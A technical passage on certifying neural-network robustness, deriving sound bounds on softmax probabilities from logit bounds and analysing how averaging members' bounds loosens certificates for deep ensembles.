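| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network looks less robust than the narrower one, but that may be an artefact of the time limit. If all its undecided cases were robust, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%. At 8/255, few cases remain undecided, and certified accuracy is limited mainly by the networks themselves, which misclassify more than 40% of images without any attack. The competition used 60 problems from these six networks, chosen so that most were hard, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them.

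Marzari and colleagues estimate the limits on hidden units from random samples of the region, then run the usual linear relaxation. In their experiments, this certified radii up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case methods could. However, the guarantee holds only with high probability (at least 99%), so the result is not a sound bound.

These figures can also understate the work needed to bound an ensemble's probabilities. Competition problems are yes-or-no questions, typically whether one logit stays above the others, so a verifier can stop as soon as it has proved that the difference is positive. Bounding a probability requires knowing how small the difference can get. A verifier may certify a member's label in two seconds by proving that the difference is at least 0.1, when its true minimum is 3. Raising that bound towards 3 can take many more splits than getting it above zero did.

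## Turning logit bounds into probability bounds

A verifier doesn't need probability bounds to show which class a single network ranks first. Softmax keeps the logits in order, so the verifier can drop the softmax layer and compare logits, as *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026) points out. This shortcut doesn't work for an ensemble that averages probabilities, because the average depends on how large each member's probabilities are. The formulas below cover one member, so they omit the index $m$.

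### The extreme probabilities in a logit box

Suppose a verifier has proved a logit box, with limits $l_k \le z_k \le u_k$ for every class $k$. Since a class's probability rises with its own logit and falls with every other, it is lowest when its own logit is at the lower limit and all the others are at their upper limits, and highest in the opposite case:

$$p_k^{\min} = \frac{e^{l_k}}{e^{l_k}+\sum_{j\neq k} e^{u_j}}, \qquad p_k^{\max} = \frac{e^{u_k}}{e^{u_k}+\sum_{j\neq k} e^{l_j}}.$$

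Wei and colleagues call these constant bounds because they don't vary with the logits. The upper one is the same as the cap on confidence that Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein derived. Both bounds are sound because the box contains every set of logits that the network can produce in the input region. They are also exact for the box, since each is the probability at one of its corners.

If three classes have logits in $[2,3]$, $[0,1]$ and $[-1,0]$, class 1 is least likely at the corner $(2, 1, 0)$, where its probability is $e^2/(e^2+e+1) = 7.389/11.107 = 0.665$. The other probability bounds follow in the same way.

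| | Logit | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 2 to 3 | 0.665 | 0.936 |
| Class 2 | 0 to 1 | 0.045 | 0.259 |
| Class 3 | −1 to 0 | 0.016 | 0.107 |

Logit bounds of a given width produce the widest probability intervals when a member's probability for a class is near 0.5. The log-odds of a class, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, equal its logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the other classes' exponentiated logits. If every logit can move by $r$ in either direction, the worst case lowers the class's own logit by $r$ and raises all the others by $r$, so the log-odds fall by exactly $2r$. In the example, $r$ is 0.5, so the log-odds of class 1 can move by 1 to either side of 1.69, their value at the centre of the box. With the same $r$, a class with probability 0.5 at the centre would get the interval $[0.269, 0.731]$, and a class with probability 0.99 would get $[0.973,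 0.996]$.

### Better constants from logit differences

The constant bounds are exact for the box, but the network may never reach the corners where they occur. If the verifier has bounded differences of logits directly, it can do better. Write $d_j = z_j - z_1$ and suppose that $a_j \le d_j \le b_j$ for every rival $j$ of class 1. Then

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ge 2} e^{b_j}} \;\le\; p_1 \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ge 2} e^{a_j}}.$$

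If only a logit box is known, the best available limits on the logit differences are $a_j = l_j - u_1$ and $b_j = u_j - l_1$, and the formula gives the same numbers as before. Bounding the differences directly often gives narrower limits, as in the earlier two-class network with logits $2h_1 + 2h_2 + 0.5$ and $h_1 + h_2$. Its logit box, $[0.5, 2.5]$ and $[0, 1]$, puts the probability of class 1 between 0.378 and 0.924. The exact range of $z_1 - z_2$ is $[0.5, 1.5]$, which puts the probability between 0.622 and 0.818 and so proves, as the logit box does not, that class 1 always has probability above 0.5.

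With three or more classes, the probability bound can be loose even when the ranges for the logit differences are exact, because the formula assumes every rival class is at its highest at the same time. Bounding every class's probability this way also requires bounding the difference between each pair of logits, or 45 pairs for ten classes and 4,950 for a hundred.

Bounding differences helps in the same way inside transformers. For each token (a piece of a word or a patch of an image), an attention layer computes a score for every token, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and outputs a weighted average. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* that the scores computed for one token share a common factor, so part of the uncertainty cancels when one score is subtracted from another. They also describe an "exact" version that looks for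 the extreme differences by local search from several starting points. This search can miss the true extreme, and the value it returns is then not a sound bound.

### The exact range of a weighted sum

Many useful claims involve more than one class. The probability margin $p_1 - p_2$, for example, is a weighted sum of the probabilities with weights 1, −1 and 0. Subtracting the constant upper bound on $p_2$ from the constant lower bound on $p_1$ gives a sound lower bound on the margin, which is $0.665 - 0.259 = 0.406$ in the three-class example. This bound is loose because $p_1$ reaches its minimum only if $z_3 = 0$, while $p_2$ reaches its maximum only if $z_3 = -1$. The exact minimum of the margin over the box is 0.421.

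The loss can be much larger. If the three intervals are $[1.2, 2.2]$, $[0, 1]$ and $[-1, 2]$, class 1's logit still exceeds class 2's everywhere, so the margin is always positive. But the lowest probability of class 1 is now 0.247 and the highest probability of class 2 is 0.424, so subtraction gives a lower bound of −0.177 on the margin, whereas the exact minimum is 0.045.

Using the fact that probabilities sum to one might fix this. Zhang, Huang and colleagues do so for attention weights. In their example, three weights lie in $[0.5, 0.7]$, $[0.3, 0.5]$ and $[0.2, 0.4]$. Subtracting the second weight's upper limit from the first weight's lower limit gives a margin of zero. But the three lower limits already add up to 1, so the weights must be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the margin is 0.2.

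Requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 never improves the bound on the margin between two classes if all the intervals are constant bounds from the same logit box. When class 1 has its lowest probability and class 2 its highest, the remaining probability is always between the sum of the other classes' lower bounds and the sum of their upper bounds, so the requirement doesn't exclude this case. In the three-class example, the remainder is 0.075, and class 3 can be anywhere from 0.016 to 0.107. The requirement does help with other sums. Adding the upper bounds for classes 2 and 3 gives 0.366, whereas subtracting the lower bound for class 1 from 1 gives 0.335, which is exact.

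Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solve the problem for any weights $c_1, \dots, c_K$. Write $y_j = e^{z_j}$, so that the weighted sum becomes

$$F = \sum_j c_j p_j = \frac{\sum_j c_j y_j}{\sum_j y_j}.$$

Now hold every $y_j$ fixed except $y_i$. With $A$ for the rest of the numerator and $D$ for the rest of the denominator,

$$F = \frac{c_i y_i + A}{y_i + D}, \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial y_i} = \frac{c_i D - A}{(y_i + D)^2}.$$

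The sign of this derivative doesn't depend on $y_i$, so $F$ is increasing, decreasing or constant in $y_i$. Moving $y_i$ to at least one end of its interval therefore doesn't increase $F$. If we start at any minimum and do this for each logit in turn, we reach a corner of the box where $F$ has the same minimum value.

A box with $K$ logits has $2^K$ corners, about $10^{30}$ for a hundred classes. That is too many to check, but we can find the minimum by checking only $K+1$ of them. Let $\rho$ be the minimum value of $F$. Then $\sum_j (c_j - \rho)\,y_j$ is at least zero everywhere in the box and equals zero where $F$ is smallest, so a point that minimises $F$ also minimises this sum. We can minimise each term of the sum separately. A class with $c_j < \rho$ must be at its upper limit and a class with $c_j > \rho$ at its lower limit, while a class with $c_j = \rho$ makes no difference. We don't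 know $\rho$ in advance, but if we sort the classes by increasing weight, the ones at their upper limits come first, so we need to check only one corner for each possible number of classes at the upper limit, from $0$ to $K$.

For the margin $p_1 - p_2$, the order is class 2 (weight −1), class 3 (weight 0), class 1 (weight 1), and the candidates are:

| Classes at their upper limit | Logits | $p_1 - p_2$ |
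|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0, −1) | 0.730 |
| 2 | (2, 1, −1) | 0.446 |
| 2 and 3 | (2, 1, 0) | 0.421 |
| 2, 3 and 1 | (3, 1, 0) | 0.730 |

Class 3 is set to its upper limit because its weight of 0 is below the minimum of 0.421, so extra probability for class 3 lowers the margin. The maximum of a weighted sum is the negative of the minimum found with the signs of the weights reversed. Constant bounds are the special case in which one class has weight 1 and the others have weight 0.

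After sorting, running totals supply all the candidates in a single pass, so sorting takes most of the time and the work grows only as $K \log K$. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi checked their program against a search of all corners for up to 16 logits. The results agreed to within $5\times10^{-7}$, and at 16 logits the sorted version was about 300 times faster. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, also concludes that softmax is not the hard part of verifying attention. The problem becomes NP-hard because each score is a product of two quantities that can both vary, and the final softmax of a classifier adds no such products.

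A sound lower bound has to hold at every point of the box, including the minimising corner, so it can't exceed the value there. A better bound requires information beyond the weights and the box, such as which combinations of logits the network can produce.

### Bounds that remain functions of the logits

CROWN's linear functions of the input contain that information, but constant bounds discard it. Keeping it requires softmax bounds that depend on the logits. For a convex solver, the lower bound must be convex and the upper bound concave, so that the points between them form a convex set. Softmax is neither convex nor concave, so Wei and colleagues split it into simpler steps and bound each step.

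Their exponential-reciprocal construction starts from the sum $S = 1 + \sum_{j\ge2} e^{d_j}$ and then takes $p_1 = 1/S$. Both the exponential and the reciprocal are convex, so each curve lies below its chord, the straight line joining the two ends of its graph over an interval. The chord of $e^{d_j}$ over $[a_j, b_j]$ is

$$C_j(d_j) = \frac{(b_j - d_j)\,e^{a_j} + (d_j - a_j)\,e^{b_j}}{b_j - a_j}.$$

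Replacing each exponential by its chord makes $S$ larger and gives a lower bound on $p_1$. Keeping the exponentials and replacing the reciprocal by its chord gives an upper bound:

$$L_{\mathrm{ER}} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ge2} C_j(d_j)}, \qquad U_{\mathrm{ER}} = p_{\min} + p_{\max} - p_{\min}\,p_{\max}\,S.$$

Here $p_{\min}$ and $p_{\max}$ are the constant bounds for class 1.

The other construction goes through the logarithm. It takes $\log p_1 = -\log S$ first and then the exponential. The name log-sum-exp refers to $\log S$, which is a convex function of the logits, so $-\log S$ is already concave and can stay as it is in an upper bound. Only the final exponential needs a chord:

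$$U_{\mathrm{LSE}} = p_{\min} + (p_{\max}-p_{\min})\,\frac{\log S_{\max} - \log S}{\log S_{\max} - \log S_{\min}},$$

where $S_{\max} = 1/p_{\min}$ and $S_{\min} = 1/p_{\max}$. One can rewrite $U_{\mathrm{ER}}$ in the same form, with $S$, $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ in place of their logarithms. Since the logarithm is concave, the fraction with logarithms is never the larger of the two, so $U_{\mathrm{LSE}}$ is always at least as tight as $U_{\mathrm{ER}}$.

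All the slack in $U_{\mathrm{LSE}}$ comes from that chord. Ataei uses the same kind of chord for attention weights and bounds its slack by $p_{\max}\,w^2/8$, where $w$ is the width of the interval for the logarithm of the probability. In the three-class example, $w = \log(0.936/0.665) = 0.342$ for class 1, so $U_{\mathrm{LSE}}$ is at most 0.014 too high anywhere in the box. If the box shrinks so that $w$ halves, this limit falls to about a quarter of its value, while the distance from a typical point to a constant bound only halves.

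With two classes, the lower bounds have a similarly neat relationship. $L_{\mathrm{ER}}$ is a weighted harmonic mean of $p_{\min}$ and $p_{\max}$. Replacing $\log S$ by its chord and then exponentiating gives the weighted geometric mean with the same weights, and a harmonic mean never exceeds the geometric one. So for two classes Wei and colleagues have a complete ordering:

$$L_{\mathrm{lin}} \le L_{\mathrm{ER}} \le L_{\mathrm{LSE}} \le p_1 \le U_{\mathrm{LSE}} \le U_{\mathrm{ER}} \le U_{\mathrm{lin}}.$$

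The older linear bounds $L_{\mathrm{lin}}$ and $U_{\mathrm{lin}}$ come from work on transformers in 2020 and 2021. They replace both the exponential and the reciprocal with straight lines.

### The exception for more than two classes

With more than two classes, $L_{\mathrm{LSE}}$ can fall below $L_{\mathrm{ER}}$, though the rest of the chain still holds. $\log S$ now depends on several differences at once and has no simple chord, so Wei and colleagues offer two substitutes. The plain version divides $e^{z_1}$ by the sum of the chords of all the exponentials $e^{z_j}$, including that of class 1. The shifted version first subtracts the logit with the highest midpoint from all the logits. This leaves softmax unchanged but moves most of the exponents below zero, where the exponential is flatter and its chords are closer to the curve. However, the differences range over wider intervals than the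 logits do. If class 1 has the highest midpoint, the shifted version is the same as $L_{\mathrm{ER}}$.

The centre of the three-class box, $(2.5, 0.5, -0.5)$, shows how the bounds compare for a likely class and an unlikely one.

| At the centre of the box | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant lower bound | 0.665 | 0.045 |
| Older linear lower bound | 0.776 | 0.075 |
| Exponential-reciprocal lower bound | 0.778 | 0.077 |
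| Plain log-sum-exp lower bound | 0.748 | 0.101 |
| Shifted log-sum-exp lower bound | 0.778 | 0.105 |
| **Actual probability** | **0.844** | **0.114** |
| Log-sum-exp upper bound | 0.854 | 0.159 |
| Exponential-reciprocal upper bound | 0.863 | 0.202 |
| Older linear upper bound | 0.877 | 0.649 |
| Constant upper bound | 0.936 | 0.259 |

The exception applies to class 1, where the plain log-sum-exp bound is looser than the exponential-reciprocal one. For class 2, the plain log-sum-exp bound is much tighter. All these bounds are sound, so a verifier can compute several and keep the tightest.

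The table includes a linear upper bound of 0.649 on a probability that a constant already limits to 0.259. Wei and colleagues trace this kind of failure to the older method's lower bound on each exponential, a tangent line whose point of contact is chosen so that the line never becomes negative on the interval. When a difference ranges over an interval wider than about 1.75, this rule makes the line equal zero at the lower end. If this happens for every rival, the method's lower limit on $S$ is 1, the value $S$ would have if class 1 had no rivals, and the upper bound on the probability starts from 1. This happens in the example, where every difference has an interval of width 2.

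### The synthetic experiment

To see how common these effects are, Wei and colleagues generated random sets of probabilities, with one class more likely on average than the rest, and converted them to logits. They put a box around each set of logits, extending 0.2, 1 or 2 in every direction. They made 100 boxes for each setting, drew 1,000 random points from each box, and measured the average distance between each bound and the true probability.

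With boxes of half-width 1, the older linear upper bound on an unlikely class was at least ten times as far from the true value as the constant bound with 16 classes, and more than a hundred times as far with 128. At half-width 0.2, it was closer than the constant bound. This fits the explanation above, because the intervals for the differences are then 0.8 wide, well below 1.75. The exponential-reciprocal upper bound was much closer to the true value than the older linear one, and the log-sum-exp bound roughly halved the remaining distance. That factor of two hardly changed with the number of classes or with how dominant the most likely class was.

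The lower bounds were less uniform. The older linear bound was better than a constant, and the exponential-reciprocal bound improved on it only slightly. The plain log-sum-exp bound was best when the most likely class had an average probability below about 0.8, and the shifted one was best above about 0.9. For unlikely classes, the better of the two reduced the distance by a factor of at least 2.5 compared with the exponential-reciprocal bound. There was no gain for a dominant class, because the shifted and exponential-reciprocal bounds coincide there. The exponential-reciprocal bound beat the log-sum-exp bounds in a minority of cases.

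These averages come from points spread evenly over a box. A solver searches for the worst point the network can reach, which may lie in a part of the box where the ranking differs.

### Tangent planes

The nonlinear bounds need a general convex solver, which is what Wei and colleagues used for their deep ensembles. Back-substitution in the style of CROWN needs linear functions. These are easy to get, because a convex function lies above all its tangent planes and a concave function lies below them. Any tangent plane to $L_{\mathrm{ER}}$, for example, is a sound linear lower bound:

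$$p_1 \;\ge\; L_{\mathrm{ER}}(c) - L_{\mathrm{ER}}(c)^2 \sum_{j\ge2} \frac{e^{b_j}-e^{a_j}}{b_j-a_j}\,\bigl(d_j - c_j\bigr),$$

where $c$ is the point of contact. The older linear bounds introduce an error at each step and then compound the errors. A tangent plane linearises only once, after the nonlinear steps have been put together.

Suppose that, inside the three-class box, a single input value $t$ between −1 and 1 controls the logits, with $z_1 = 2.5$, $z_2 = 0.5 + 0.5t$ and $z_3 = -0.5 - 0.5t$. As $z_2$ rises, $z_3$ falls. The constant bound uses the highest values of both $z_2$ and $z_3$, although they cannot occur together, and gives 0.766 for class 1. Substituting the formulas for the logits into the tangent plane at the centre gives $0.8273 - 0.0305\,t$, so the probability is at least 0.797. The true minimum is 0.798.

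Without such a link, a plane can be a worse bound than a constant. Over the full three-class box, the tangent plane for class 1 at the centre drops to 0.646 in the worst corner, below the constant bound of 0.665. In the synthetic experiment, replacing curves with planes loosened the lower bounds on likely classes and the upper bounds on unlikely ones only slightly. For upper bounds on likely classes and lower bounds on unlikely ones, the planes were always at least about 0.3 times as far from the true value as the constant bound, while the curves got much closer.

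Wei and colleagues also tested tangent planes inside attention layers. On a medium-sized network that classifies handwritten digits, where each pixel could change by about 5 of 256 brightness levels, the older linear bounds certified 30.0% of 500 test images. Tangent planes certified 62.4% with the exponential-reciprocal bounds and 71.6% with the shifted log-sum-exp version. On a transformer that classifies film reviews, the improvement was at most 2.2 percentage points.

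Some solvers can't use curved functions but can handle a maximum. For these, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, use the fact that $\log\sum_{j\neq i} e^{z_j}$ lies between the largest rival logit and that logit plus $\log(K-1)$. With $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$,

$$\sigma\bigl(z_i - \max_{j\neq i} z_j - \log(K-1)\bigr) \;\le\; p_i \;\le\; \sigma\bigl(z_i - \max_{j\neq i} z_j\bigr).$$

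The paper prints a plus sign before the last logarithm in the lower bound. This can't be right, since three equal logits would then give a lower bound of 2/3 on a probability of 1/3. The paper replaces $\sigma$ with 35 linear pieces, with an error of at most 0.005. Apart from this error, the formula is exact for two classes, but it gets looser as classes are added. With ten classes, if a single rival holds practically all the remaining probability, the true value can be 0.75 when the lower bound is 0.25. The method suited the paper's examples, small networks of up to 50 neurons. For one that rates credit risk, the paper proves that no input with a confidence above 0.75 has a nearby input with a different label.

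### What exact optimisation gains in practice

If a verifier has only the box, the curved bounds can't beat the exact method. For a single class they match it, because the chords meet the exponentials at the corners. For weighted sums they are looser, and Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi measured by how much on randomly generated attention problems. They compared their method with the log-sum-exp bounds of Wei and colleagues and with GaLileo, a linear relaxation from 2024, which they reimplemented because its code is not public. The table shows the average distance between each lower bound and the lowest value an attack found, over 600 trials per row.

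| Number of scores | Log-sum-exp bounds | GaLileo (reprogrammed) | Exact method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.525 | 0.471 | 0.456 |
| 8 | 0.589 | 0.523 | 0.497 |
| 16 | 0.632 | 0.553 | 0.521 |
| 128 | 0.677 | – | 0.543 |

The exact method was always the tightest, and at 128 scores it was 24 times as fast as the log-sum-exp bounds. But it closed only 13–20% of the gap those bounds left, and with 32 or more scores, neither method certified any case. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages the log-sum-exp bounds, because it reduces them to numbers over a box and so loses the advantage of their being functions.

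Inside trained networks, the gains over plain CROWN were sometimes large. For classifiers distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones at a radius of 0.03, the share of correctly classified images that received a certificate rose from 20.3% to 77.8% with images divided into 16 patches, and from 46.5% to 92.5% with 49 patches. With all ten digits, 16 patches and a radius of 0.02, it rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%.

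α-CROWN was a stronger competitor. On a small attention layer with four scores and a radius of 0.05, the exact method certified 15 of 24 cases and α-CROWN 12. On a larger block at radius 0.03, α-CROWN won by 41.0% to 33.7%, and at radius 0.05 the exact method won by 16.3% to 6.7%. α-CROWN relaxes softmax but keeps the scores tied to the input, whereas the exact method solves softmax perfectly after cutting that tie, and which of these matters more varies from case to case. For complete attention blocks, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi therefore compute both a plain CROWN bound and their own and keep the higher one, which is sound because both are. On pictures of clothing at radius 0.02, this raised certified accuracy from 5.6% to 14.0%.

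The softmax step takes very little time. In a complete block for handwritten digits, the combined method took 1.13 seconds per image, of which sorting and checking the candidates took an estimated 0.0002 seconds. Nearly all the rest was spent bounding the quantities that enter and leave the softmax. Slack also has other sources. In a tiny test problem with two softmax functions that share an input, the total slack was still 0.379 after exact optimisation, of which 0.228 came from treating the scores as independent and 0.151 from letting each softmax have its own worst input.

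## Averaging the members' bounds and what is lost

Once every member has a proved bound on its probability, averaging those bounds always gives a sound bound for the ensemble. However, this bound can be far from the ensemble's true range even when every member's bound is exact.

### Why the average is sound

Let $f_m(x)$ be a quantity that every member computes, such as its probability for class 3 or its probability margin between two classes. Suppose that $L_m \le f_m(x)$ for every input $x$ in the region. At any single $x$, all $M$ inequalities hold together, so adding them and dividing by $M$ gives

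$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L_m \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m(x) \;=\; \bar f(x).$$

The inequality holds for every $x$ in the region, so its left-hand side is a sound lower bound on $\bar f$. The same argument gives upper bounds, and it extends to weighted averages with nonnegative weights. If five members have lower bounds of 0.91, 0.88, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.86 on the probability of "benign", the ensemble's probability is at least 0.84. If the verifier runs out of time on the fourth member, zero is still a sound lower bound for it, and the ensemble's bound falls to 0.72.

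The proof uses all the members' bounds at the same $x$, so each bound must hold there. If one member's bound holds for a radius of 2/255 and the others' for 3/255, the average holds only for 2/255. Averaging also lowers the guaranteed confidence when the bounds hold only with high probability, as the sampled bounds of Marzari and colleagues do. If five bounds each fail with a probability of at most 1%, the probability that at least one fails is at most 5%.

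The order of the steps matters too. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, prove the same result for ensembles of decision trees. They extend it to ensembles that apply a monotonic function to the sum of the trees, and they count softmax as monotonic. This is a mistake because the proof needs a function whose outputs never fall when its inputs rise, and raising one logit lowers the probabilities of all the other classes. For example, suppose two summed logits each range from 0 to 1. Softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.5 when both logits are at their lower limits or both are at their upper limits, but 0.731 when the logits are 1 and 0. The mistake doesn't affect random forests, where the function only divides the sum by the number of trees.

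The order of averaging and scoring affects how tightly an ensemble's score can be bounded. Wei and colleagues describe a shortcut that finds a worst-case score for each network and averages the scores. For the negative log-likelihood, averaging the probability bounds before taking the logarithm gives a bound that is never looser and often tighter, because $-\log$ is convex. If two networks have lower bounds of 0.9 and 0.5 on the probability of the true class, averaging these first shows that the ensemble's score is at most 0.357, while averaging the two scores gives a bound of 0.399.

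### From the members' labels to the ensemble's label

If every member keeps a positive margin for the same class, the ensemble does too, so an ordinary label certificate for each member is enough to certify the ensemble's label.

The converse fails for two reasons. First, a strong member can make up for a weak one. Margin bounds of 0.5 and −0.2 average to 0.15, which certifies the ensemble even though the second member has no certificate.

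The other reason is that members can have their lowest probabilities at different inputs. Take two classes, an input $x$ between −1 and 1, and two members with logit differences $0.5 + x$ and $0.5 - x$. Each member's probability for class 1 falls to 0.378 at one end of the region, so each member changes its label. But where one member is at 0.378, the other is at 0.818, and the ensemble's probability stays between 0.598 and 0.622. The ensemble's label therefore never changes, but the average of the members' lower bounds is 0.378, which is too low to prove this.

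*Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) describes robustness of the average as a less strict requirement than certifying each member independently. The paper also proves that a certificate for the average carries over to a system that requires its members to be unanimous. If every member favoured the same rival to class $j$ at some input, the average would favour that rival too, which is impossible if the average always favours $j$. The converse does not hold. With two classes and two members, if one member gives the rival 0.9 and the other gives it 0.2, they are not unanimous, but the rival wins with an average of 0.55.

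### The slack identity

To see where the ensemble's slack comes from, add and subtract the average of the members' true minima:

$$\underbrace{\min_x \bar f(x) - \frac1M\sum_m L_m}_{\text{ensemble's slack}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m \Bigl(\min_x f_m(x) - L_m\Bigr)}_{\text{members' average slack}} \;+\; \underbrace{\min_x \bar f(x) - \frac1M\sum_m \min_x f_m(x)}_{\text{shared-input gap } G}.$$

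Better relaxations, optimised slopes and more branching can reduce the members' average slack, but the shared-input gap would remain even if every member's bound were exact. The gap is never negative because each member's true minimum is a sound lower bound on that member, and by the proof above the average of such bounds can't exceed the minimum of $\bar f$.

The gap can also be understood as the price of dropping a constraint. The average of the members' minima is the solution of a problem in which each member has an input of its own:

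$$\frac1M\sum_m \min_x f_m(x) \;=\; \min_{x^1,\dots,x^M} \frac1M\sum_m f_m(x^m).$$

The real ensemble has the additional constraint $x^1 = x^2 = \dots = x^M$. Wei and colleagues include this constraint when they analyse an ensemble as a whole, and point out that analysing each network separately relaxes it. *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (2022) enforces the constraint by merging the members into one composite network with a single input layer.

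The members' ranges limit how large the gap can be. Let $R_j$ be the width of member $j$'s true range. At the input where member $m$ is lowest, every other member $j$ is above its own minimum by at most $R_j$. The gap is therefore at most $\frac1M\sum_{j\ne m}R_j$, and averaging this limit over all choices of $m$ gives

$$G \;\le\; \Bigl(1-\frac1M\Bigr)\,\bar R,$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean of the true widths. The true widths are usually unknown, but the widths of the proved intervals can replace them, since they are at least as large. If the intervals of five members are 0.02 wide on average, the gap is at most 0.016, and there is little to gain from analysing the members together.

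### When the gap is zero

The gap is zero exactly when the region contains an input where every member reaches its minimum. If there is such an input, the ensemble's average there equals the average of the minima, so nothing is lost. Conversely, suppose the gap is zero, and let $x^*$ be an input where the ensemble's average is lowest. The amounts by which the members exceed their own minima at $x^*$ then average to zero. None of these amounts is negative, so all of them are zero, and every member reaches its minimum at $x^*$.

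An ensemble meets this condition if its members are identical copies, or if their outputs all rise and fall with the same underlying score. An ensemble whose members take different parts of the input, such as the audio and video of a clip, also meets it under the maximum norm. Every input value can then change independently, so the worst audio and the worst video can occur together. Under the Euclidean norm, changes to the audio and video share one budget. A perturbation that uses all of it on the audio leaves the video unchanged, and the gap is usually positive.

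For linear functions there is an exact formula. If $f_m(x_0+\Delta) = c_m + a_m\cdot\Delta$, the dual-norm rule from back-substitution gives

$$G \;=\; \varepsilon\,\Bigl(\frac1M\sum_m \lVert a_m\rVert_q \;-\; \Bigl\lVert \frac1M\sum_m a_m \Bigr\rVert_q\Bigr).$$

With $a_1 = (3,-4)$, $a_2 = (3,4)$, the maximum norm and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each member alone can fall by 0.7. The average has coefficients $(3, 0)$ and can fall by only 0.3, because the effects of the second input value cancel. The gap is 0.4. Under the maximum norm, a gap appears whenever an input value has coefficients of opposite sign in two members. Under the Euclidean norm, it appears unless all the nonzero coefficient vectors point in the same direction.

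Real networks' probabilities are nearly linear over a small region, so the formula suggests which ensembles have large gaps. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh, 2019) plots the coefficients of linear bounds for two networks on an image of a handwritten 1. The ordinarily trained network had noisy coefficients all over the background, while the adversarially trained one, which was trained on attacked images, was sensitive almost only to the digit's pixels. There is no reason to expect this noise to have the same sign in every member, so ordinary deep ensembles probably have larger gaps, relative to their members' ranges, than adversarially trained ones. Zhang and colleagues choose the members' weights to make this noise cancel, though their ensembles average rescaled logit margins, not probabilities.

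### Two members that move in opposite directions

The clearest example again has two classes and an input $x$ between −1 and 1. Member A has the logit difference $1 + x$ and member B has $1 - x$. Their probabilities for class 1 are:

| Input | Member A | Member B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = -1$ | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.690 |
| $x = 0$ | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| $x = 1$ | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.690 |

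Each member's exact range is [0.500, 0.881], so averaging the members' ranges gives the same range, but the ensemble's true range is [0.690, 0.731]. As $x$ moves away from 0, one member's logit difference rises and the other's falls by the same amount. Softmax is flatter at the higher value, so one member gains less probability than the other loses, and the average is highest at 0 and lowest at the two ends of the input interval.

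Both members' bounds are exact, so the shared-input gap accounts for all the slack, which is 0.190 for the lower bound and 0.150 for the upper bound. The lower bound's gap is half the members' width of 0.381. This is the largest gap possible for two members of that width, and it occurs because each is at its highest where the other is at its lowest. The averaged interval is more than nine times as wide as the true range. It doesn't prove that class 1 stays ahead, because it includes 0.5, which is a tie.

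If member B is instead a second copy of member A, averaging the bounds gives the same interval as before, [0.500, 0.881], but the interval is now exact because the ensemble behaves like member A alone.

The opposite extreme is a pair of members with logit differences $x$ and $-x$. Their probabilities for class 1 add to 1, so the ensemble's probability is 0.5 at every input. Averaging the members' bounds gives [0.269, 0.731], so the gap is the interval's entire width.

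Making the region smaller reduces the gap, but not necessarily relative to the width of the ensemble's true range. If $x$ in the main example ranges only from −0.1 to 0.1, the lower gap falls from 0.190 to 0.020. But the true range shrinks much faster, to a width of less than 0.0005, and the averaged interval is now more than 80 times as wide as the true range.

### Are averaged bounds looser?

The ensemble's slack is at least the average of its members' slacks, since the gap is never negative, but it can be smaller than the slack of the loosest member. For example, if two members have slacks of 0.02 and 0.20 and the gap is 0.03, the ensemble's slack is $0.11 + 0.03 = 0.14$, which is less than the second member's 0.20. The ensemble's slack can also exceed every member's, as with members A and B above, which both have zero slack while their ensemble has 0.190.

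The averaged interval runs from the mean of the members' lower bounds to the mean of their upper bounds, so its absolute width is the mean of the members' widths and can't exceed that of the widest member. In the main example, its width is 0.381, the same as each member's. Comparing only the widths of the intervals would therefore not reveal a problem.

The true width of the average is smaller than the mean of the members' true widths by the sum of the lower and upper gaps, because the members' highs and lows partly cancel. In the main example, the difference is $0.381 - 0.041 = 0.340$, or $0.190 + 0.150$. This cancellation doesn't reduce the proved width, so the ratio of proved width to true width is at least as large for the ensemble as for the members taken together (the sum of their proved widths divided by the sum of their true widths).

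Even this measure has exceptions if one instead averages the members' separate ratios. Suppose one member has a proved width and a true width of 0.40, a ratio of 1, and another has a proved width of 0.10 and a true width of 0.01, a ratio of 10. If there is no gap, the ensemble has a proved width of 0.25 and a true width of 0.205. Its ratio is about 1.2, far below the members' mean ratio of 5.5, because the member with the loose bound has an output that varies very little.

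The slack of the lower bound is the relevant measure for someone who needs to know whether a probability stays above 0.6. The ensemble of members A and B never falls below 0.690, but the averaged bound of 0.500 is too low to prove that it stays above 0.6.

### Why separate logit boxes allow nothing better

No formula can recover any of the gap from the members' logit boxes alone. The best possible bound from the boxes is the average of each member's exact minimum over its own box, which the method of sorting and checking $K+1$ corners finds quickly.

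Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove the corresponding statement for a single softmax, and their argument extends to several. Let $v_m$ be the exact minimum for member $m$, and let $z^m$ be a corner of its box where the minimum occurs. A method that receives only the boxes must return a bound that is sound for every ensemble with those boxes. One such ensemble has an input $t$ between 0 and 1 that controls all the members' logits. At $t = 0$, every member $m$ is at its worst corner $z^m$. As $t$ grows, each logit moves linearly, reaching the other end of its interval at $t = 1$. Each logit therefore covers exactly its given interval. At $t = 0$ the ensemble's average equals $\frac1M\sum_m v_m$, so any larger lower bound would be false for this ensemble.

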